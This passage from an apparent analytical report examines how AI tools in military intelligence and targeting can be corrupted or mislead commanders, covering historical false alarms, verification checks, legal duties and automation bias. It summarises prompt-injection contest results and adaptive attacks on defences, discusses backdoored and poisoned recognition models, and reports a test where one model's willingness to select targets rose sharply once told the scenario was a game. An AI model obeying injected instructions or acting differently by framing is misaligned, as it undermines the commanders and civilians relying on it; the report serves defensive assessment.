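Such instructions are more likely to succeed when the attacker can make many attempts. In a public red-teaming contest that year, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3% of the time, but they got most agents to break most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injections and related attacks, adapting their method to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of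 the defences, although the original tests had mostly put the success rate near zero.

An assessor should assume that some hidden instructions will get through and ask what they could achieve. They can do less harm through a tool that can only write a draft than through one that can also edit the target database or send a report. Staff can remove invisible text by converting each document to an image and extracting the text with optical character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person could see. This does not remove visible instructions, and it introduces reading errors when scans are poor.

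Keeping the tool on a classified network does not solve the problem if the tool still receives outside material. The chatbot in the ship incident combined secret intelligence with public information, which anybody can publish.

### False satellite pictures

Pictures can mislead a language model or an analyst just as text can. The Gentle Light's *A.I. fakes about the war with Iran spread widely online* cites a New York Times count of more than 110 AI-generated videos and images about the war, with millions of views. Some supported false claims that Iran had destroyed the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, a story that The Debrief also traced to pro-Iranian campaigns. Most such fakes imitate footage from the ground, and the carrier story would not mislead the US Navy, which knows whether it has lost a carrier.

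A fake satellite picture is more likely to end up in an intelligence file. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian state, posted before-and-after pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. AFP reported that researchers had traced the picture to a year-old Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, and that somebody had altered the image with AI. The same cars were in the same places in both pictures.

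An older method is to alter a real picture or give it a false date. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images of Ukrainian missile launchers, dated around the day of the attack. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images and concluded in 2015 that the vegetation and the marks on the ground matched an earlier month.

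Shadows provide another check on the date and time. An object of height *h* casts a shadow on level ground of length

$$\frac{h}{\tan(\text{height of the sun in degrees})}$$

A 20-metre tower casts a shadow of about 17 metres when the sun is 50 degrees above the horizon, and about 35 metres when it is at 30 degrees. If the sun would have been at 50 degrees at the stated time but the shadow measures 35 metres, the time or the picture is wrong. This check exposes careless fakes and wrong dates, but not edits that leave the original shadows alone, such as a crater painted on a runway.

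An army that receives images directly from its own satellites, with a record of every transfer, is much less exposed to corrupted images than one that takes them from social media. The best check on an image of unknown origin is to identify the satellite operator and obtain the original file, or to order a new image from another satellite. The first may take an hour and the second a day or more, depending on orbits and cloud. Until then, analysts should treat the image as an unverified claim, even if a language model has described it confidently.

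### Checking a report before anybody acts on it

The checks below start with the one most likely to stop a false report quickly. The times are rough estimates for one analyst checking a two-page report with ten factual claims.

| Check | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the raw item | 10 to 30 minutes, more if a translator is needed | A raw item that is itself false |
| Trace each claim | About 50 minutes | A claim that accurately repeats a bad source |
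| Count independent origins | 30 to 60 minutes | Shared origins that nobody recorded |
| Mark what a machine wrote | Under a minute if software logs it, up to 30 minutes otherwise | Errors that people made |
| Have someone argue the opposite | 30 minutes of a second person's time | Anything neither person knows |

The raw item is the manifest, the recording or the original picture, not a summary of it. In the ship's case, a reader could have compared the manifest with the words "nuclear weapons programme". If the manifest listed ordinary goods, the reader would have asked what else supported the finding. If the entry was ambiguous, a cargo specialist could have said so. Officials found the mistake once they looked closely, so the evidence needed to doubt the report was available to them.

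To trace a claim, the analyst finds the exact passage behind it and checks that the passage supports the whole claim. A link to a document is not enough, because models attach real citations to statements that the cited documents don't support. The analyst should classify each claim as directly stated, inferred or unsupported, and look especially for qualifiers in the source that the report has dropped. When time is short, the analyst should first check the claim on which the action depends.

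To count origins, analysts trace each source back to someone who observed something. Reports that trace back to the same page, informant or intercept count once. Shared mistakes suggest a common origin, because independent witnesses rarely misspell a ship's name the same way. If a source's origin stays unknown, it is cautious to treat it as a copy, but this will sometimes discard a genuine confirmation, which is harmful when the threat is real.

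Reports should label machine-written text claim by claim, so that readers know whether software translated a sentence, shortened it or drew the conclusion. For the ship, one line would have been enough to say that a chatbot had identified the cargo and nobody had confirmed it. A label on the whole document soon becomes useless if almost every document carries one, much as commanders learned little from warnings on a large share of the Iranian target records. Readers also should not trust a report more because its layout is polished.

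The person who argues the opposite should read the raw items before the report and try to build the best innocent explanation for them. A colleague with real doubts is a better choice than someone assigned the role. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that groups came up with more original solutions when a member truly disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Another chatbot is a weak substitute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model that reads the same planted documents is even less independent.

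Together, the five checks take between two hours and about three hours and twenty minutes per report. No command can run all five on each of the 6 million pages that Maven processes a day, so it has to reserve the full sequence for reports that may lead to the use of force. If 20 such reports arrived each day, checking them would take 40 to 67 hours of work, or five to nine people on eight-hour shifts, which is a small staff compared with a boarding party and its aircraft.

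Whether an operation can wait for checks depends on the target. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 30 to 50 nautical miles during the full sequence of checks, which matters if it is about to enter a port but makes little difference on the open sea. Checking only the decisive claim against the raw manifest might take 15 minutes, during which the ship would move less than 4 nautical miles. Commanders can send an aircraft to watch the ship while analysts work, and hold back the boarding party until somebody has read the manifest. A missile warning does not allow even a 15-minute delay, so its checks have to be ready in advance.

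## Telling an accident from an attack

Checking a report against its raw sources can expose a false claim, but it seldom shows whether a model error or a planted document caused it. Staff usually have to investigate the cause separately, with incomplete evidence, while other people still depend on the suspect system.

Suppose the army near the river town discovers that its recognition model labelled four rocket launchers as lorries. The cause could be a scratched lens, new camouflage, poisoned training pictures or an intruder who edited the model.

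### Five steps before anybody names a cause

Investigators should first copy the exact drone pictures, the model's version and output, the relevant database entries and the logs of who changed what. The copies belong on a machine that an intruder can't write to, because somebody who can edit a model can often edit its logs too. Investigators should make these copies before anybody restarts the system. Restarting the Patriot at Dhahran would have reset its clock, which would have corrected the error for some hours but also removed the evidence of it.

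The second step is to try to reproduce the fault by running the saved pictures through the same version of the model on a separate machine. If the same wrong labels come out, the cause lies in the model or the pictures, not in a passing glitch. If they don't, the fault may be intermittent, or something on the live system may have differed. Failing to reproduce an error proves little, because a fault that occurs on 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

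Investigators next compare the system with a trusted copy, an earlier version of the model or database stored where an intruder cannot reach it. If the earlier model labels the pictures correctly, a later change caused the error, and the investigators can list the changes made since the copy. If it makes the same mistake, the cause is older than the copy or is in the pictures, as with camouflage.

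The fourth step is to check whether independent sources agree. A radar image or a scout might confirm that the objects were launchers, or show that the model was right and they were lorries.

Last, the investigators find out who could have changed the data. A log entry shows which account made a change, but somebody may have stolen that account. If the log shows no change, the cause may still be an attack, because a false radio signal or a vehicle painted to fool a sensor leaves no trace in the log.

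### Signs of attack and how they mislead

| Sign | Usual interpretation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The errors begin just before an operation | Attack | Staff use systems harder at such times, so old faults surface, and a chance error can fall at the worst moment |
| Only one kind of target is affected | Attack | A model's natural weaknesses are selective too |
| One party gains from the errors | Attack by that party | In a war, almost any error helps somebody |
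| The error returns whenever a certain object is in view | Backdoor or evasion | A model can learn a misleading shortcut that nobody planted |
| Unrelated units have the same error at once | Accident in something they share, such as an update | An attacker may have corrupted the shared update |

In February 1998, while US forces were preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq because it had an apparent motive, the timing suited it, and some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

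Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that one of these traces was a forgery, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, made the damage look like ordinary breakdowns. It changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. One of the people behind it told David Sanger of The New York Times that the plan was for the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. An attacker could similarly make a recognition model slightly worse each month, so that the decline looks like distribution shift. A dormant backdoor is even harder to diagnose,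 because it produces no bad output to investigate until somebody uses the trigger.

### From a 5% suspicion to a 30% one

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to weigh a sign of attack. They multiply the prior odds of an attack by how many times more likely the sign is in an attack than in an accident.

Suppose the army thinks attacks cause 5% of serious faults in its recognition model, so the odds that a given fault is an attack are 1 to 19. It then finds that the model mislabels only launchers. If 40% of attacks and 5% of accidents would produce such a selective pattern, the pattern is eight times as likely after an attack as after an accident. The odds of an attack become 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%.

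Whether 30% is enough depends on what the army wants to do. The threshold comes from comparing the harm done by the two possible mistakes, as it did for a weapon that must either continue or abort. If leaving an intruder in the system would do nine times as much harm as isolating it unnecessarily, the threshold is 10%, and the army should isolate the system. Accusing a state needs far stronger evidence. If a false accusation would be 19 times as harmful as failing to name a guilty state, the threshold is 95%. The 30% is also the chance that anybody attacked, so the chance that a particular state did may be lower. If the investigators think there is a 60% chance that any attacker was the neighbouring state, the chance that the neighbour did it is 60% of 30%, or 18%.

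The result moves a great deal with the starting estimate, called the *prior*:

| Prior chance of attack | Evidence 2 times likelier under attack | Evidence 8 times likelier | Evidence 64 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

Two independent signs that are each eight times more likely in an attack than in an accident would justify the last column. But signs are often related. If the errors affect only launchers and also help the side that owns launchers, the second sign adds almost nothing to the first.

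The ratio of eight is also uncertain. If attackers learned that selective errors arouse suspicion and spread their errors more widely, so that only 10% of attacks looked selective, the ratio would fall to two and the probability of an attack would fall from 30% to 10%. Even under the original figures, errors that don't look selective are only weak evidence of an accident, since they would lower the probability of an attack from 5% to about 3%.

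The prior probability of an attack is poorly known because nobody has a complete count of attacks. One of the few public sets of figures comes from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 147 conferences that duty officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. None of the 147 threats was an attack, which suggests a prior below about 2%.

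These figures describe open missile attacks in peacetime. Past records are a worse guide to hidden tampering, because investigators who mistake attacks for accidents record them as accidents. If an army has found two attacks among 100 faults but recognises only a quarter of attacks, the true share is 8%. If the evidence is eight times more likely under an attack than an accident, a prior of 2% gives a 14% probability of attack, and a prior of 8% gives 41%. The prior also rises when a war begins, by an amount that nobody can measure in advance. Holland Michel's point that data failures are inevitable is a good reason to start by assuming that an accident is more likely, but it doesn't give a figure for the prior. Investigators should therefore calculate the probability of attack for several priors and check whether the decision changes. If they isolate a system whenever that probability exceeds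 10%, the same evidence supports isolation for any prior above about 1.4%.

### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

Diagnosis is hard in nuclear early warning because officers have only minutes to decide whether missiles are really coming. That question differs slightly from whether corrupted data is an accident or an attack, but the methods are the same. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and explains that software simulating an attack, which was running to test NORAD's computers, had somehow transferred to the live warning display.

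The data looked convincing because it was designed to resemble an all-out attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that it also appeared at four command posts at once, so it did not look like a local glitch. But all four displays depended on the same NORAD computers, so they were effectively one source. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers exposed the error within minutes by checking the raw data from satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him.

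Finding out that the warning was false was much easier than finding out why it had appeared. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether human error, a computer fault or both had caused it, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

The next alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

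NORAD's own screen never displayed the false missiles because its data arrived by another route, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The fault was in the equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines to those posts by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

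NORAD ran the system in the same configuration again to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. A program installed after the first alarm to detect a repeat failed to do so. Reproducing the fault was sound practice, but the system was still connected to the command posts, so the test caused another false alarm. The suspected chip did not fail again in later tests. Without the repeat on 6 June, investigators would have had a much weaker case against the chip and more difficulty ruling out a hidden intruder.

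Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he distrusted the new satellites and reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He put the odds that he was right at only 50-50, according to the journalist David Shipler (2022), who draws on an interview Petrov gave to *The Washington Post*.

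Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun, the satellite and a US missile field in Montana were aligned at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. They call this explanation a guess, but Shipler writes that an investigation confirmed it.

Petrov also noted that Soviet radar had detected no missiles. At first, this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because an independent check that finds nothing is evidence only once it could have detected something. Radar could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes, radar would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles existed. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*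 likewise notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles worked only because the fault happened to show an unlikely attack. The 1979 test data, by contrast, depicted the attack that officers expected. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. An enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks could also have begun with a small attack.

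### Accidents that enemies use, and attacks that hit others

A fault can be both an accident and an attack, which the calculation so far has not allowed for. An opponent who learned that Patriot batteries failed after about 20 hours could have waited until then to fire a missile, deliberately exploiting an accidental clock error. Nothing suggests that Iraq knew about this weakness. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether officers who had coped well with stray data could have handled a real attack that came just after it.

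Investigators should determine both what made an error possible and whether anybody exploited it. Finding a faulty chip or a natural weakness in a model explains how the error could occur, but doesn't rule out exploitation. To check for that, investigators can compare when the errors occurred with when the opponent acted. If a model misses launchers only in low sun, and launchers have begun to move mainly at dawn, the opponent has probably noticed the weakness.

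Deliberate interference can also harm people it wasn't aimed at. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of interference with satellite navigation, and the airline suspended the route for a month. Estonia blamed Russia. Even if Russia sent the signals, the cancelled flights don't show whether it meant to disrupt the airport or to protect its own territory from Ukrainian drones.

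On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost satellite navigation as it approached Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack. It was then damaged from outside, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft, and mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system. The interference, the missiles and the faults need separate explanations, and only the first two involved deliberate acts.

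The range of receivers affected by a false signal can help to show whether it was aimed at a particular target. If it affects every receiver within 100 km, including those on fishing boats and airliners, the sender was probably covering an area. If it affects one drone but not others nearby, somebody may have aimed at that drone, or its receiver may be broken. Swapping the receiver is a quick way to check for a fault.

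### The cost of each misjudgement

If officers mistake an accident for an attack, their response may alarm the other side. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked whether American alerts could set off Soviet ones in a chain reaction, and an unnamed US defence official would not rule it out.

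One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting a Soviet attack, and he was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in another call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June fits the time of the call better, since that alarm began before 3 a.m. in Washington, while Forden places the November one shortly before 9 a.m.

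Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and many further steps lay between starting engines and attacking. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, thought the same faults could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The senators may be right about what happened that June, but Sagan's objection is stronger for planning because nobody can choose when a fault occurs.

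If officers mistake an attack for an accident, the intruder stays in the system and learns what the victims fail to notice. Stuxnet's operators reportedly had time to vary their attacks while the plant dismissed staff over the failures. Repeated accidents make officers more likely to mistake an attack for another accident. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead officers to ignore a real attack warning.

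Both risks are reasons to start with steps that staff can reverse. They can reconnect an isolated feed if it turns out to be sound, but they can't undo a retaliatory strike. Even isolation is dangerous if the feed is the only source of warning, so the fallback should be running first. It also helps if the people who decide whether the country is under attack don't manage the response, as Hart and Goldwater recommended. They admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

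### Mistakes and the duty to verify

Under the law of armed conflict, a commander is not a criminal merely for being wrong. After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him there, and the judges assessed his decision on what he knew at the time.

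Honesty alone is not enough, however, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The common test is what a reasonable commander would have done, and *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* says this leaves commanders a significant margin. The duty still applies when they use software. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that AI decision-support systems may propose targets and also calculate the expected civilian harm, so a commander may need to verify both the target and the calculation.

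The US attack that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 shows how much room the law leaves to treat such an attack as an accident rather than a war crime. The aircraft's targeting system first pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew did not act on the contradiction. The military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime and called the attack a "tragic accident", according to *Mistakes in War* (2024).

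That outcome reflects a distinction between crimes and other violations. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so an honest but careless mistake may not be a war crime, though the state can still have broken its duty to verify. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also excuses the state. Outsiders can rarely judge what was reasonable because, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes, they lack access to the military information behind the decision.

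The same test applies to a commander whom the enemy has deceived. A commander who attacks a decoy has not committed a crime if it would have fooled a reasonable commander who had taken every feasible precaution. Decoys and false signals are generally lawful ruses, but killing or injuring by feigning civilian status is banned under the rule against perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in legal protection. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* points out that this rule is hard to apply when the enemy deceives an AI system, because it presupposes a victim with beliefs and the system has none. The difficulty is smaller if a person approves the attack on the system's advice, because that person can hold a false belief.

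It is less clear who is responsible if a false signal leads the enemy to bomb civilians. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers an army that makes its forces appear to be in a place where civilians happen to be. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes that responsibility should pass to the deceiver when the harm was foreseeable. That seems fair if the deceiver chose a false location inside a town. But if all responsibility passed to the deceiver, the attacker would have less reason to check the target, so it would be better to hold each side to its own duties.

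### Isolating, falling back, restoring and rechecking

Staff cannot reasonably rely on a feed they know is faulty, whatever the cause. They should block it from reaching target lists and weapons, and keep the preserved copy for the investigators. Leaving an intruder connected and watching them can reveal who they are, but this is safe only if nothing they alter can reach a real decision.

The backup has to differ from the system that failed. In June 1980 NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, so the faulty equipment could not affect it. The officers lost some displays used for detailed assessment. A backup running the same model on the same database would have kept those displays, but it would also have had the same fault. Crews also need practice with the more limited backup, or they will go back to the suspect system under pressure.

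Staff restore the system from a copy made before the earliest possible corruption, which may have happened long before the first visible error. Suppose the first wrong label appeared on 20 March, but an unexplained login occurred on 1 March. A copy from 19 March could contain an intruder's changes. A copy from February is safer but lacks weeks of genuine updates, which staff would have to check against their sources before re-entering. Staff should replace a poisoned model without waiting to learn who poisoned it because, as Hershkovitz warns, the tools for tracing the attacker remain immature and costly.

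Staff need to recheck decisions made over the same period. If the system made 40 recommendations a day for 20 days, and the logs show that 10% of those 800 used the suspect data, staff can start with those 80. They should check targets awaiting a strike first, then people in custody or under surveillance, then completed strikes. They should also look for models trained on the bad outputs. If a completed strike may have harmed civilians, repairing the data is not enough. Meier and Hill explain in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* that allegations of civilian harm require an investigation of the facts, the lessons and whether individuals should be held accountable.

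Repairs tend to prevent only a repeat of the last failure. After the 1979 false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, although it had earlier refused NORAD a separate test computer for lack of funds. Seven months after that alarm, a chip failed. In testimony to Congress, GAO (1985) blamed the false alarms on a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures. The summary of that testimony in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* adds that false events were still occurring.

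Some repairs prevent more than one failure. Replacing the chip would have removed only one fault, but NORAD also changed its line tests from blank attack warnings to ordinary test messages, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). After that, a stray digit in a line test could not produce a report of 200 missiles, whichever component had failed.

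## Deciding which systems need the most scrutiny

No command has enough people to audit every database, retest every recognition model and trace every claim in every report, so an assessor has to choose where to start. One way is to score each system from 1 to 5 on five factors and start with the highest-scoring systems.

### Five factors

*Harm if wrong* is the worst plausible result of a single wrong output. *Ease of outside influence* is how easily someone outside the organisation can change the data the system uses. *Shortness of time* is how little time staff have to check an output before it takes effect. *Lack of an independent source* is high when no other source in routine use could contradict the system. *Decisions per fault* is the number of decisions that one bad record, faulty component or poisoned model can affect.

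| Factor | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Wasted time or equipment | A few deaths | Mass death |
| Ease of outside influence | An intruder must get into a closed network | Some material comes from outside | Paint or a radio transmitter is enough |
| Shortness of time | Weeks | Several hours | Minutes or seconds |
| Lack of an independent source | Staff routinely compare several | One exists but is not always available | Staff routinely use none |
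| Decisions per fault | One | Dozens | Hundreds, or every user at once |

The next table applies the factors to four typical systems. The scores are illustrative judgements, and a real system could differ from its type.

| System | Harm | Outside influence | Short time | No independent source | Decisions per fault | First four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early warning | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
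| Targeting decision support | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Autonomous munition | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Intelligence drafted by a language model | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 17 |

Early warning scores low on outside influence because the public has no access to its sensors or communication lines. It also scores low on lack of an independent source because radar can be used to check satellite data. Targeting support gets a 5 for lack of an independent source because the target list, the no-strike list and the reviews may all draw on the same records. Anyone who can build a decoy can influence a munition, but each munition normally makes only one attack. A drafted report often includes material from the public web, though staff usually have hours to check it.

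The munition outscores targeting support by 17 to 15 on the first four factors, but adding the fifth puts targeting support ahead by 20 to 19. Early warning ranks first on harm alone.

### The US safety standard

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety (2012, updated 2023), ranks each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two into a risk level, which determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

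Severity in the standard corresponds to harm in the five-factor method, but the standard's top category, catastrophic, begins at a single death. All four systems in the table could kill somebody, so all four would be rated catastrophic, and severity would not help an assessor choose between them.

Probability is a useful measure of the risk from accidents but not from attacks, because an opponent can reproduce a rare fault at will. Nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, so the second, third and fourth factors replace it. They cover whether an opponent can reach the data and whether anybody would notice the corruption in time.

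The standard rates software by combining the severity of a hazard with how much control the software has over it, because the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine. Software that controls a catastrophic hazard autonomously gets an index of 1, the strictest level, and developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. Software that only gives an operator information for a decision can be classed as "influential", which gives it an index of 3 for the same hazard. Developers then have to analyse only the requirements and architecture, but must still do in-depth safety testing.

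An assessor who classified targeting support as influential would thus examine it less thoroughly than a munition, because a person makes the decision. The standard also does not account for the number of decisions. It helps settle how deeply to analyse software once somebody has chosen it, but it is a poor guide to which data feeds to examine first.

### What the scores can and cannot settle

A lead of one point means little. Suppose each score in the two leading rows is equally likely to be one too high, correct or one too low, independently of the others. Ignoring the limits of the scale, the munition would then tie with targeting support or overtake it in about 42% of cases. Two teams should score the same systems separately. Where they differ by two points or more, the disagreement probably depends on a fact that somebody needs to check.

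Adding the scores also assumes that every factor matters equally. Let the weight of the fifth factor be *w* and leave the others at 1. Targeting support then leads the munition only if

$$15 + 5w > 17 + 2w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Early warning ranks first if harm counts more than three times as much as each of the other factors. The language model ranks first if an assessor leaves out time and decisions per fault and counts harm double. It then scores 16, while the munition and targeting support score 15 each and early warning scores 13. No system in the table scores at least as high as another on every factor, so the order always depends on the weights. People who disagree about the order should therefore debate the weights, which are a matter of policy, separately from the scores, which are mostly a matter of fact.

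A five-point scale also understates differences in harm, because only two points separate a few deaths (3) from millions (5). A sensible remedy is to give a full review to any system that scores 5 for harm, whatever its total.

The scores depend on where the assessor draws the boundary of a system. The munition gets a 2 for decisions per fault because one munition hits one target. If 10,000 drones carry the same recognition model, a backdoor in that model affects all of them. Raising the munition's score to 4 for this reason would bring its total to 21, ahead of targeting support. An error in a drafted intelligence report can also carry over into a target record and send a munition to the wrong building, so the report's score should include the harm its readers could do by acting on it.

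The individual scores are often more useful than the total because they help identify what to fix. Targeting support has its highest scores for lack of an independent source and decisions per fault, so it needs a database audit and a comparison with outside information. The munition scores highest on outside influence and time, so it needs field trials with decoys and false signals. If giving targeting staff a routine independent source cut that score from 5 to 2, targeting support's total would fall to 17, the same as the language model's.

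### The case for each order

One argument for examining autonomous weapons first is that an opponent controls much of what such a weapon sees, and nobody can correct it in its last seconds. With the other three systems, a person at least has a chance to notice the mistake. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, adds that federal law does not clearly bar weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The number of such weapons is also likely to grow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A single fault can do more damage when more weapons share the same model, which weakens the objection that the damage would be limited.

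The argument for starting with targeting support is the number of strikes it informs. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so even a rare data fault could misdirect several. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they can use AI. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be literally true, but AI could still give a person a wrong reason for making one.

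Nuclear warning systems need the most scrutiny if systems are ranked by expected harm. Suppose false warnings had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a war that killed 100 million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, more than six times the toll at Minab. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, it would be 10 deaths a year. Nobody knows the true figure, and past false alarms give only limited guidance because people caught all of them.

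The value of scrutinising a system also depends on how much further work would reduce the expected harm. Early-warning systems already have independent sensors and have been scrutinised for decades. If another year of work reduced their risk by 1%, it would prevent 10 expected deaths a year. If an error on the scale of Minab would otherwise happen every year, halving its chance would prevent 78. On these assumptions, targeting support deserves more scrutiny, but only while the warning system's independent checks remain in place. Early warning should become the top priority if there is a proposal to merge its data feeds or to let one model interpret both radar and satellite data.

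A fourth view is that the main danger is data that people maintain badly, and that AI could reduce it. The mistake at Minab and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade both started with wrong information that people had supplied or failed to correct. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab. He compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, whose rare accidents attract more attention than their overall record. He also says that computer vision can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but that staff usually request this only after a reviewer has noticed an anomaly. Running the comparison on every target would remove the need for someone to suspect a problem first.

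Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, recently showed current language models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including one with children in a playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian report on the test, says that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of ordinary runs. Results varied widely between developers. These were general-purpose models given only pictures, so a system that also searched business listings might do better. But up-to-date images were evidently not enough to keep this model from marking the school, and they had not always been enough to prevent mistakes by people.

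In a separate part of the test with drone scenes, GPT-6 Astra's willingness to select targets rose from 6% to 92% when the testers said the scenario was a computer game. An assessor should therefore test a model with the exact instructions it will receive in service, because changing the wording can alter its behaviour more than changing the picture. Vals AI cautions that its test does not measure targeting accuracy in real combat.

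The fourth view is persuasive about where many fatal errors start. It also justifies placing targeting support high on the list, because that is where neglected records turn into strikes. A trial of each AI tool on entries that people have already checked would show whether it improves the records. Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", which could cancel out the benefit.

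### How much credit human review deserves

Having a person review each output should make a system safer and so lower its priority for scrutiny, but experiments on automation bias suggest that review often reduces risk less than it seems to.

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. The students knew the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

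Professionals also make mistakes when AI suggestions are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

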